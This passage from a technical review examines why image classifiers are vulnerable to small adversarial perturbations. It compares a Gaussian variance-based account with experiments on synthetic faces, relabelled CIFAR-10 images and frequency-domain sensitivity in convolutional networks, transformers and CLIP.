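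The synthetic faces are robust because their classes lie far apart in the low-variance directions. In the male/female data, the average distance from an image to the nearest cloud of the other class is 6.2, and the average perturbation needed to fool the best classifier is about 3. These data resemble the earlier case μ = (1, 1), in which the low-variance coordinate remains a strong signal under attack.

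In the asymmetric version, Richardson and Weiss added to each class one cloud with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, placed near the mean of the whole dataset. The best classifier must now separate a narrow cloud of one class from a wide cloud of the other. In one dimension, suppose class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and class B has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Class B is more probable everywhere except within about 0.03 of zero, so a tiny shift moves a typical point of class A across the boundary. The average perturbation that fools the best classifier falls from 3.3 to 0.9 on the male/female data and from 3.0 to 0.5 on the digits 0 and 6.

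This vulnerability comes from a difference in variance between the classes, so it can't occur in the two-class Gaussian model, whose classes share one covariance. The vulnerability in the two-coordinate example comes from a difference in variance between directions, combined with a small class mean in the low-variance direction.

### Networks and kernel machines on the same data

Richardson and Weiss then trained a convolutional network, a linear support vector machine, and a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel on each symmetric dataset. The RBF machine scores an image by its similarity to the training images, which falls smoothly with distance. The researchers let an attack use perturbations of any size and recorded the average ℓ2 length of the successful ones. For faces, perturbations shorter than about 1.5 are almost invisible, while those of length 3 visibly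 change the picture.

| Task | Best classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On all 15 datasets, the network was at least 98% accurate but more fragile than the best classifier. Changing its width, depth or training time didn't help, nor did increasing the number of training images to a million, so estimation noise is an unlikely explanation. Richardson and Weiss also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The only setting that produced a robust network lowered its accuracy well below the best classifier's.

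They conclude that the fragility comes from the learning method, because the data allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The linear SVM complicates this conclusion because it classified every synthetic test set perfectly, yet small perturbations fooled it. A linear SVM looks for the separating plane farthest from the training points, so probably no linear rule would have been much harder to fool. These datasets therefore contain a fragile linear pattern that predicts the label perfectly, as well as a robust nonlinear one. A network that learned the linear pattern would be using a useful, non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, even though the best classifier doesn't need it.

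The RBF machine's advantage may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Its accuracy on the synthetic faces ranged from 86% to 100%, so some of its robustness came from trading away accuracy. An attack with no size limit should succeed on every image, but here it failed on 8% to 26% of the faces. Richardson and Weiss averaged only over the successful attacks, and a better search might have found shorter perturbations. However, they repeated some of the experiments with a stronger attack and got similar lengths.

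The ranking was the same on real photographs. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the RBF machine was more robust than the network, but its clean accuracy was 7% lower on average. Nobody knows the best classifier for real images, so this comparison can't show whether the difference comes from a poor learner or from a real conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Their simplest demonstration is the closest to the two-class Gaussian model. They used two face photographs as class means in 49,152 dimensions and added noise of equal variance in every direction. Fisher's rule is then parallel to the class-mean difference, so the model predicts no tilt toward fragile directions. The best classifier was robust, since fooling it took a visible change to the face, but a convolutional network trained on the same data was vulnerable. The data had no variance differences to exploit, so the Gaussian account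 can't be the only explanation for how networks fail.

### Training under extreme corruption

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) reports another way that a network differs from the linear model. Hayes trained linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes with equal variances and positive class means, against an ℓ∞ adversary whose budget could be many times the class mean. With such a budget, no classifier can beat chance under attack, but the classifiers still learned, as measured by their accuracy on clean data.

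His analysis uses the linear loss −y(w·x), for which the worst attack adds ε‖w‖₁. Each training step then changes the weight wⱼ, on average, in proportion to

μⱼ − ε if wⱼ is positive, and μⱼ + ε if wⱼ is negative.

If ε is smaller than the class mean μⱼ, the weight grows without limit. If ε is larger, the weight falls whenever it is positive and rises whenever it is negative, so it hovers around zero. Each rise is bigger than each fall, so the weight spends more steps above zero than below. The rises and falls balance when the weight is positive on a fraction (μⱼ + ε)/(2ε) of steps, which is 83% when ε is 1.5μⱼ and 52.5% when ε is 20μⱼ.

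In 100 dimensions, with means and variances of 1, the classifiers reached perfect accuracy on clean test data for training budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4. At a budget of 10, accuracy with the linear and cross-entropy losses averaged between 80% and 90%. With the hinge loss, accuracy swung between 0% and 100% during training.

One step in Hayes's argument incorrectly states that any weight vector with only positive entries gives the lowest possible error. With two coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 1, the weights (1, 1) give an error of 7.9%, while (1, 0.01) gives 15.6%. The mistake doesn't affect the simulations.

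For comparison, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks. At ℓ∞ budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, its test accuracy never rose above 10%, the accuracy of guessing. In the linear model, the adversary shifts every point of a class by the same vector, so the differences between those points don't change and the average update still contains μ. Against a network, the adversary can change each image differently, and a budget of about half the pixel range can turn any image into nearly uniform grey.

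Hayes offers this as a warning against carrying results over from simple Gaussian data to images. We can learn little from it about unequal variances, since his variances are all equal. The linear loss he analyses would hide their effect anyway, because its average gradient without an adversary is μ for any Σ. Ordinary training with that loss therefore never divides by the variances, so it doesn't amplify the narrow directions.

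### Recovering a known robust direction

Kumano ran the most direct test of the Gaussian account on trained models. The simulation, mentioned earlier, has 100 dimensions, ten of them informative, and uses variances that make the standard and robust rules point in clearly different directions. The i-th informative coordinate has class mean i/10. The variances are chosen so that Fisher's weights fall by a constant ratio from 10 on the first coordinate, which has the smallest mean, to 0.1 on the tenth, which has the largest. The other 90 coordinates have mean zero and variance 10⁻⁶.

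The adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. For these values, the formulas for the best rules give Fisher's rule an accuracy of 99.3% on clean points and 5.4% on attacked points. They give the robust Bayes classifier 94.3% and 77.8%. The two weight vectors are 61° apart, and the robust one is 38° from the class-mean difference, so aligning the weights with μ does not produce the robust classifier.

Kumano trained ten-layer models on 1,000 tasks and tested them on 40,000 new ones, varying the number of labelled examples, called demonstrations, in the input. The average accuracies over five runs were:

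| Demonstrations | Standard training, clean | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the adversarially trained models came within 0.3 points of the robust Bayes classifier on both measures. Kumano also compared the direction of the learned weights with the robust Bayes direction. In a larger run with 40,000 training tasks and 100,000 demonstrations, the cosine between them rose with depth and approached 1 at ten layers. Comparing directions is a stricter check than comparing errors because robust error is nearly flat around its minimum. A two-layer model, for example, already had nearly optimal robust error.

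The ordinarily trained models became more accurate and, on average, less robust as the number of demonstrations grew from 10 to 100. We would expect this if the fragile weights carry real information and aren't just noise. However, the robust accuracy of these models varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 to 16 points at 100 or 1,000 demonstrations. The models were also far less fragile than Fisher's rule, so ordinary training stopped well short of the rule it would reach with unlimited data.

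Kumano's model has only four trained numbers per layer, and its output is a linear function of the point to be classified. It can therefore be vulnerable only through its weight vector. The experiment thus confirms that training finds the weights predicted by the theory, but it can't reveal the kind of fragility that convolutional networks developed on equal-variance data.

Kumano's experiments on images, including the earlier one on Tiny ImageNet, used six-layer transformers with ordinary, nonlinear attention. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The pattern matches the theory, but there is no known robust direction to compare the result with.

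### Training on relabelled adversarial images

Instead of generating data, Ilyas and colleagues edited CIFAR-10. They wanted to know whether the patterns that adversarial perturbations change are useful for classifying normal images. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, choose a target class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target.
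2. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog now has the label "cat".
3. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on the original, unaltered test set with its correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class. The new classifiers did far better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10:

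| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a classifier that learned the visible content of the pictures would learn to label dogs as cats and get the original test set wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come largely from patterns that the small perturbations added.

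The two-coordinate example behaves in the same way. If we perturb every point against the standard classifier (2, 20) with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and give it the opposite label, Fisher's rule for the relabelled data has weights of about (−1.95, 29.8). Only the weight on the narrow coordinate has the correct sign, but the rule is still 72% accurate on the original data. Its accuracy exceeds 50% exactly when the budget is greater than 0.40, the distance from the class mean to the standard boundary.

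If the narrow coordinate contains no class signal, so that μ = (2, 0), and the classifier has the same weights (2, 20) by accident, it is still 92% accurate and just as easy to attack. But a rule trained on the relabelled points is now only 23% accurate on the original data, because the perturbations have added a pattern that doesn't predict the class there. In the Gaussian model, the experiment therefore distinguishes weights that reflect class signal from weights that are noise, even though an attack exploits both equally well.

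Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set in which mainly robust patterns predict the label. For each image x, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. An ordinary classifier trained on the resulting images was accurate on the original test set and fairly robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both classifiers were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness comes from the training images.

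The experiments support the claim that networks use fragile patterns that predict the label, but not the claim that the fragility comes from low variance, because they don't measure the variance of any pattern. Their results are equally consistent with narrow directions, like the one in the two-coordinate example, and with many weak coordinates of ordinary variance, as in the model by Tsipras and colleagues.

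*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on the paper, raised the possibility that the new classifier copies the old one, whose outputs supplied the labels. The reply points out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, which rules out copying the weights. The new classifier could still be copying the features that the old one uses, but that is what the team claims is happening.

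### Leakage from robust features

A perturbation aimed at a target class may also shift robust patterns slightly toward that class. In the two-coordinate example, an attack with a budget of 0.5 moves the wide coordinate by 0.05. If the targets are random, that shift is the only link between the wide coordinate and the label. A linear classifier trained on this coordinate alone would still learn a small positive weight, and any positive weight classifies 97.7% of the original points correctly. High accuracy after training on random targets is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses fragile patterns.

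Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated the size of this effect on CIFAR-10. Using the relabelled images, he trained a linear classifier on only the ten class scores of a robustly trained linear model, for which he could prove robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.25. The classifier was 23.5% accurate on the original test set when the targets were random, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but only 6.81% accurate when they were fixed. Accuracy below the guessing rate means that the robust scores led the classifier toward the wrong labels.

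Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is the Restricted ImageNet result (87.9%). The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so robust features account for a larger share than he reports. The estimate is also a lower bound, since nonlinear robust features could leak more. He concludes that the random-target result should be interpreted cautiously, while the fixed-target result is better supported.

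In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern about leakage and said it was one of the main reasons they built the fixed-target dataset. A robust feature stays correlated with the original class under a small perturbation, so in that dataset it can only mislead the new classifier. In their view, the leakage doesn't affect their main claim.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

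Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network without containing any useful pattern. An ordinary attack follows the gradient of one network toward the target class. Nakkiran trained ten other networks from different random starting points and chose each step of the attack to keep them confident in the correct class. This removes changes that would also fool the other networks and leaves those specific to the network under attack.

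The table compares his perturbations with ordinary ones when the target is always the next class in the list. He used each attack to relabel CIFAR-10, trained a new network on the result, and measured how often that network gave an unaltered test image its true label and how often it gave the next label.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | New network gives true label | New network gives next label |
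|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, Nakkiran | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, Nakkiran | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fool the original network about as often as ordinary ones, but they almost never transfer, and a network trained on them learns the shifted labels. The two-coordinate example gives a similar result when the weight on the narrow coordinate is noise. So the same network can be vulnerable through both useful patterns and its own quirks, and the attack method determines which the perturbation exploits. Even ordinary perturbations don't always exploit mainly the useful patterns. In the ℓ∞ experiment, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one.

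Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile directions in the data. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule separates the two kinds of image even if an adversary changes every pixel by up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 examples until it had fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included. An adversarial change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image, although the network had still been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the mislabelled images, the network's output had to change steeply between nearly identical inputs. Removing either the pixel noise or the label noise removes the fragility, which makes this an example of overfitting, like the linear classifier that Tanay and Griffin fitted to partly random images.

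In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues argued that as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features, removing the others won't make networks robust. They also saw his result as support for their view that perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features. In the original paper, Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often perturbations made for the original network fooled it. Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer, and networks don't learn from them. Engstrom and colleagues report that these perturbations fall on the same trend line.

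### Fragile and robust patterns in the same feature

Robust training can shrink a linear classifier's weight on a fragile coordinate while barely changing its other weights, but a network's internal features may not be as easy to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that fragile features in an ordinarily trained network respond to small patterns that are meaningless to people and typically entangled with larger, robust patterns. If so, a minimal change to the small pattern could be enough to create an adversarial example.

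The paper predicts from this hypothesis that perturbations made against a robust network should fool other networks more often than perturbations made against an ordinary one, and its experiments confirm this for both targeted and untargeted attacks. This evidence is indirect because the experiments measure how well perturbations transfer, not what individual features respond to. If the hypothesis is right, the fragile pattern may still predict the label, as it does in the relabelling experiments, but the damage a perturbation does would depend on how the network combines patterns as well as on the patterns' variance in the data.

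## Variance, label information and network sensitivity across image frequencies

The relabelling experiments did not show how much the data vary along the fragile patterns that networks use. For photographs, researchers can measure this by splitting images into spatial frequencies. Natural images vary little at high frequencies, so these are the obvious candidates for the low-variance directions of the Gaussian model. For the comparison to hold, high frequencies must also carry information about the label, and networks must rely on them.

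### Why fine detail has little variance

Any image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes at some angle. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of stripe cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies make up edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave an image contains, and the discrete cosine transform does the same using only cosine waves. With suitable scaling, both transforms rotate the pixel axes, so a perturbation has the same ℓ2 length in pixel and frequency coordinates.

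The power spectrum is the squared amount of each wave, averaged over many images. Apart from the contribution of the average image, it is the variance of the data along each wave. The waves are also nearly eigenvectors of the data's covariance. Objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, so the covariance between two pixels depends mostly on the distance and direction between them. If it depended only on these, and images wrapped around at the edges, the waves would be exact eigenvectors.

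In natural photographs, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of frequency. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) fitted an exponent of 2.1 to CIFAR-10 and 2.05 to ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found an exponent close to 2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies in a different image collection.

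With an exponent of 2, a wave with ten cycles across the image has a hundredth of the variance of a wave with one cycle, the same ratio as between the two coordinates of the running example. The finest horizontal or vertical stripes in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image have 16 cycles, and their variance is about 340 times smaller than that of a single cycle.

The power law is very stable. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an experiment by Ruderman, who measured an exponent of 1.81 in greyscale photographs and 1.80 after reducing every pixel to black or white. The cause of the law is less clear. Researchers have attributed it to the range of object sizes in a scene or to occlusion, where objects hide one another, but *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) concludes that occlusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for the law.

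*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) found that the eigenvalues of the CIFAR-10 covariance fall as rank to the power −1.35 between ranks 11 and 200, and noted that the exponent depends on the range of ranks fitted. In the earlier example with power-law variances, decay with exponents of 1 and 1.5 was steep enough for estimation noise alone to make a classifier fragile.

These spectra pool all the classes, so the variances include the squared class means, and a direction with small pooled variance must also have a small class mean. In the harmless case μ = (1, 1) with Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the narrow coordinate has a pooled variance of 1.01, so it would not appear as a low-variance direction here.

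In Goh's formula for robust usefulness, an ℓ2 attack of size ε reduces a direction's usefulness, which is at most 1, by ε divided by the data's standard deviation along that direction. This reduction exceeds 1 for any wave with a pooled standard deviation below ε, so the wave is a fragile feature, as is any weighted sum of such waves. Every linear classifier that relies only on high frequencies is therefore fragile.

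### Label information in single directions

Goh used a plot of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs to test whether these fragile directions predict the label. The plot uses the singular vectors of the data, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The high-frequency vectors were less useful and less robust than the others. In the two-coordinate example, by contrast, the narrow coordinate is as informative as the wide one.

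Goh then constructed useful, fragile features in two ways. In the first, he kept only the directions below a chosen level of robustness, flipped signs where needed so that each correlated positively with the label, and added them up. Suppose there are n such directions, each with standard deviation s and usefulness u. Because they are uncorrelated, their sum has standard deviation s√n, and its average product with the label is n·u·s. The usefulness of the sum is therefore u√n. Its weight vector has length √n, so the ratio ‖a‖₂/‖a‖_Σ is still 1/s. For example, a hundred directions with a usefulness of 0.05 each give a feature with a usefulness of 0.5 that is as fragile as any one of them.

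The second construction is the mixture described earlier, which combines a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. Both constructions satisfy the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but only the first uses label information from fragile directions. Goh was surprised that the fixed-target relabelling experiment can distinguish the two. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the robust part of a mixture would mislead the new classifier, as any robust pattern does in that experiment. Both sides consider finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem.

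Goh's plot shows only differences between class means. Objects appear at different positions in photographs, so the stripes of a fine wave can be light in one image and dark at the same place in another, and the class mean along that wave is probably close to zero. One class may still have much more fine texture than another. A network could use this difference, but no linear direction captures it. The two-class Gaussian model also excludes it, because both classes have the same covariance.

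### What networks can learn from high frequencies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each CIFAR-10 image into a part with frequencies up to a cutoff r and a part with the rest. They trained a ResNet-18 on one part only and tested it on the ordinary test images:

| Cutoff r | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
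|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks trained on high frequencies reached 94% to 99% accuracy on their training images but were near chance on the test images. Test accuracy underestimates the label information in high frequencies here, because the test images also contained low frequencies, which were absent from the training images.

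Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this problem by applying the same filter to the training and test images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network trained on only high frequencies was more than 50% accurate. The filtered images were nearly invisible until the researchers rescaled the pixels. A network trained on heavily blurred images, which looked like blobs of colour, was more than 30% accurate. We can't conclude that high frequencies are more informative, because the two filters aren't equally severe. Accuracy fell much faster as the researchers removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones.

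High frequencies therefore predict the label, but most of the label information they contain is also available at lower frequencies. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images after removing all but the lowest-frequency 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 cosine waves. Its accuracy on the original test set was only about three points below that of an ordinary network. A similar filter on MNIST did not reduce accuracy.

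In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) divided the 64 cosine waves of an 8 × 8 block into four bands, from low to high frequency, and randomly deleted frequencies during training. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band made little difference except on CIFAR-10.

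### Measuring sensitivity with single waves

A network may rely heavily on high frequencies even if they add little accuracy. Yin and colleagues measured this with Fourier heat maps, which show a network's error rate for each frequency of added noise. For every frequency, they added a single wave of fixed ℓ2 norm and random sign to each colour channel of many test images and recorded the error rate. The norm was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet, which changes a typical pixel by about 12% and 7% of its range. These perturbations are much larger than the usual adversarial ones, but they are not optimised against the network.

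Standard networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and increased them at the lowest. Under random noise restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

The same exchange occurs in the two-coordinate example. We can add a shift of size 1 and random sign to one coordinate, and compare the standard classifier with the best rule for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

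| Shifted coordinate | Error, standard classifier (2, 20) | Error, robust classifier (1.54, 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Narrow | 50.0% | 2.7% |

The robust classifier is more vulnerable to noise in the wide coordinate because it has little else to rely on.

Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity. Noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low ones.

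| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

### Distance to the boundary at each frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the worst case instead. They took blocks of neighbouring cosine waves, from the lowest frequencies to the highest, and searched each block for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the network's prediction. They call the length of that perturbation the margin in that block.

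On CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly uniform across frequencies. On MNIST and ImageNet, they were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, so the networks were hardest to fool by changing fine detail. The ImageNet heat maps seem to contradict this because they show only waves with up to 31 cycles across the image, while a 224-pixel image can contain up to 112. Many frequencies that look high on the heat maps are therefore low or middling on the full scale.

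Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern wasn't an exact mirror image. Sensitivity therefore follows the data and isn't determined by the architecture. The experiment doesn't show whether sensitivity follows variance or label information, because the swap moves both together.

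A synthetic test used two classes separated along one direction, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the other 99. A trained network's median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. Networks can thus learn to ignore uninformative directions, at least when the data vary enough along them to show that they don't matter.

Adversarial training raised the margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found this surprising because the ImageNet network's high-frequency margins were already much larger than the training perturbations, and the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network had hardly any energy at high frequencies.

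The Gaussian model explains both observations. A linear classifier's distance to the boundary along a coordinate is its score divided by |wᵢ|. The best robust rule adds a constant c to every variance, which multiplies this distance by (σᵢ² + c)/σᵢ², apart from a factor common to all coordinates. The multiplier is about 31 for the narrow coordinate and 1.3 for the wide one. It doesn't depend on the class mean, so the distance grows by the largest factor in low-variance directions, even where it was already large. Perturbations against the robust rule also lie mostly in the wide coordinate (85% of their squared length), because a small shift is enough to cancel the narrow coordinate's small signal.

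### The spectrum of the input gradient

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, took the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and applied the Fourier transform to it. Because the Fourier transform is a rotation, the result is the gradient with respect to the waves. They summed its squared size over all waves of about the same frequency and reported each frequency's share of the total.

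Standard networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, were most sensitive to low ones. ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, most of all to those in the middle. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset and architecture tested.

This measure favours high frequencies because they include more waves, about sixteen times as many near 16 as near 1. A gradient equally strong in every wave would still peak at the high end. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore compatible with the uniform margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found. It also fits Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial perturbations of a standard CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly over all frequencies.

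A linear classifier with equal weights on all waves would need μᵢ/σᵢ² to be constant. The class mean in standard deviations, μᵢ/σᵢ, would then be proportional to σᵢ. Each high-frequency wave would be less informative than a low-frequency one, as in Goh's plot, but would get the same weight.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with the high frequencies removed. One network was trained with a penalty on the share of its gradient outside the low frequencies.

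| Highest frequency kept | Standard | Adversarial training | Low-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.9% | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| 11 | 78.1% | 80.2% | 86.2% |
| 7 | 24.9% | 76.1% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 67.5% | 78.3% |

The standard network depends on fine detail far more than the label information requires, since the penalised network does well without it. But the Gaussian model doesn't predict such a steep fall in accuracy when fine detail is removed. If we set the narrow coordinate to zero in the two-coordinate example, the standard classifier's error rises only from 0.23% to 2.3%. Zero lies halfway between the class means, so it favours neither class. In the network, missing detail must push predictions towards some classes over others. This would make sense if the label information lies in the strength of fine texture rather than in class means.

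### Removing high frequencies does not give robustness

Early work often treated adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared 200 CIFAR-10 images with their attacked versions and found the largest relative changes at middle and high frequencies. However, it divided the change in each frequency component by the size of that component in the original image. High-frequency components are small, so a perturbation of equal strength in every component would produce the same pattern.

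Several proposed defences used JPEG compression, which discards high-frequency detail, but Yin and colleagues describe them as unsuccessful. Their heat maps suggest that this is because the standard network isn't robust at any frequencies except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies can easily find errors at others.

Wang, Wu and colleagues reported a similar limit. They smoothed the filters in a trained network's first layer, which makes the network respond less to high frequencies. The strongest smoothing raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 0.3% to 8.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training reached 40.3% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 70.7%.

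Krishnamachari and colleagues found that when they trained a network to be sensitive to middle frequencies, adversarial perturbations moved to the middle frequencies too. This is expected, because attacks follow the network's input gradient.

The frequency content of training noise also doesn't determine which corruptions a network becomes robust to. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same power spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%.

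### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues argue that the emphasis on high frequencies came from studying mainly CIFAR-10. They restricted attacks to one frequency at a time and compared the remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against standard networks, and low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies, but the relative effectiveness of attacks at different frequencies stayed similar. The networks' gradients on these datasets were already strongest at low to middle frequencies.

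Maiya and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, who had removed one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and recorded the drop in the correct class's score. In the original experiment, adversarial training shifted the greatest importance from high to low frequencies. On the two larger datasets, they found that low frequencies were already the most important in standard networks.

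Image size explains part of the difference. The finest stripes in a CIFAR-10 image have 16 cycles across its width, which is a low frequency in a 224-pixel image. Maiya and colleagues used 8 × 8 blocks, where even the lowest band includes waves with about 56 cycles across an ImageNet photograph. By the power law, these waves have about 3,000 times less variance than a wave with one cycle. An attack that succeeds at "low" frequencies may therefore still use low-variance directions.

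But image size doesn't fully explain the pattern. SVHN images are as small as CIFAR-10 images, yet SVHN networks are most sensitive to low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues also retrained networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, and they attribute the pattern to the datasets.

The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues varied the split of the training perturbation between low and high frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, putting more of it at low frequencies generally increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy, while favouring high frequencies preserved more clean accuracy. We would expect this if high frequencies add little label information in these datasets, because a classifier can then stop using them while losing little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose and then fell steeply as more of the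 perturbation went to low frequencies.

One weakness of these experiments is that the ℓ∞ attacks weren't strictly confined to their bands, because taking the sign of the filtered gradient leaks some low-frequency signal into high frequencies.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of these measurements concern convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine them using attention. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) studied three transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks were effective mainly at low and middle frequencies, unlike attacks on convolutional networks. It analyzed adversarially trained models, which may explain why the two transformer findings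 differ.

The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that transformers are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as convolutional networks. It attributes earlier claims that transformers are less vulnerable to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. The survey also describes transformers as especially sensitive to changes in the phase of low-frequency waves, which is the position of each wave's stripes in the image. Changing the phase doesn't change a wave's power, so a power spectrum doesn't show this weakness.

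Recent results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, look more like those for CIFAR-10. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) measured the gradient of CLIP's loss at each frequency and found that the model relies disproportionately on middle and high frequencies, and that attacks drifted toward the same range.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared the first layer of CLIP before and after adversarial fine-tuning. A convolutional layer multiplies each image frequency by a factor given by the Fourier transform of its filters. Fine-tuning increased these factors at low frequencies and reduced them at high ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues had found smoother first-layer filters in adversarially trained convolutional networks seven years earlier.

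However, attacks can also succeed at frequencies other than those they would use if unrestricted. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested perturbations restricted to either low or high frequencies on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Both kinds were highly effective on 400 examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

The low variance of high frequencies in natural images is well established. High frequencies also contain label information, but in a weaker form than in the two-coordinate example. Each direction carries little of it, lower frequencies contain much of the same information, and some probably lies in the strength of texture, which the Gaussian model leaves out.

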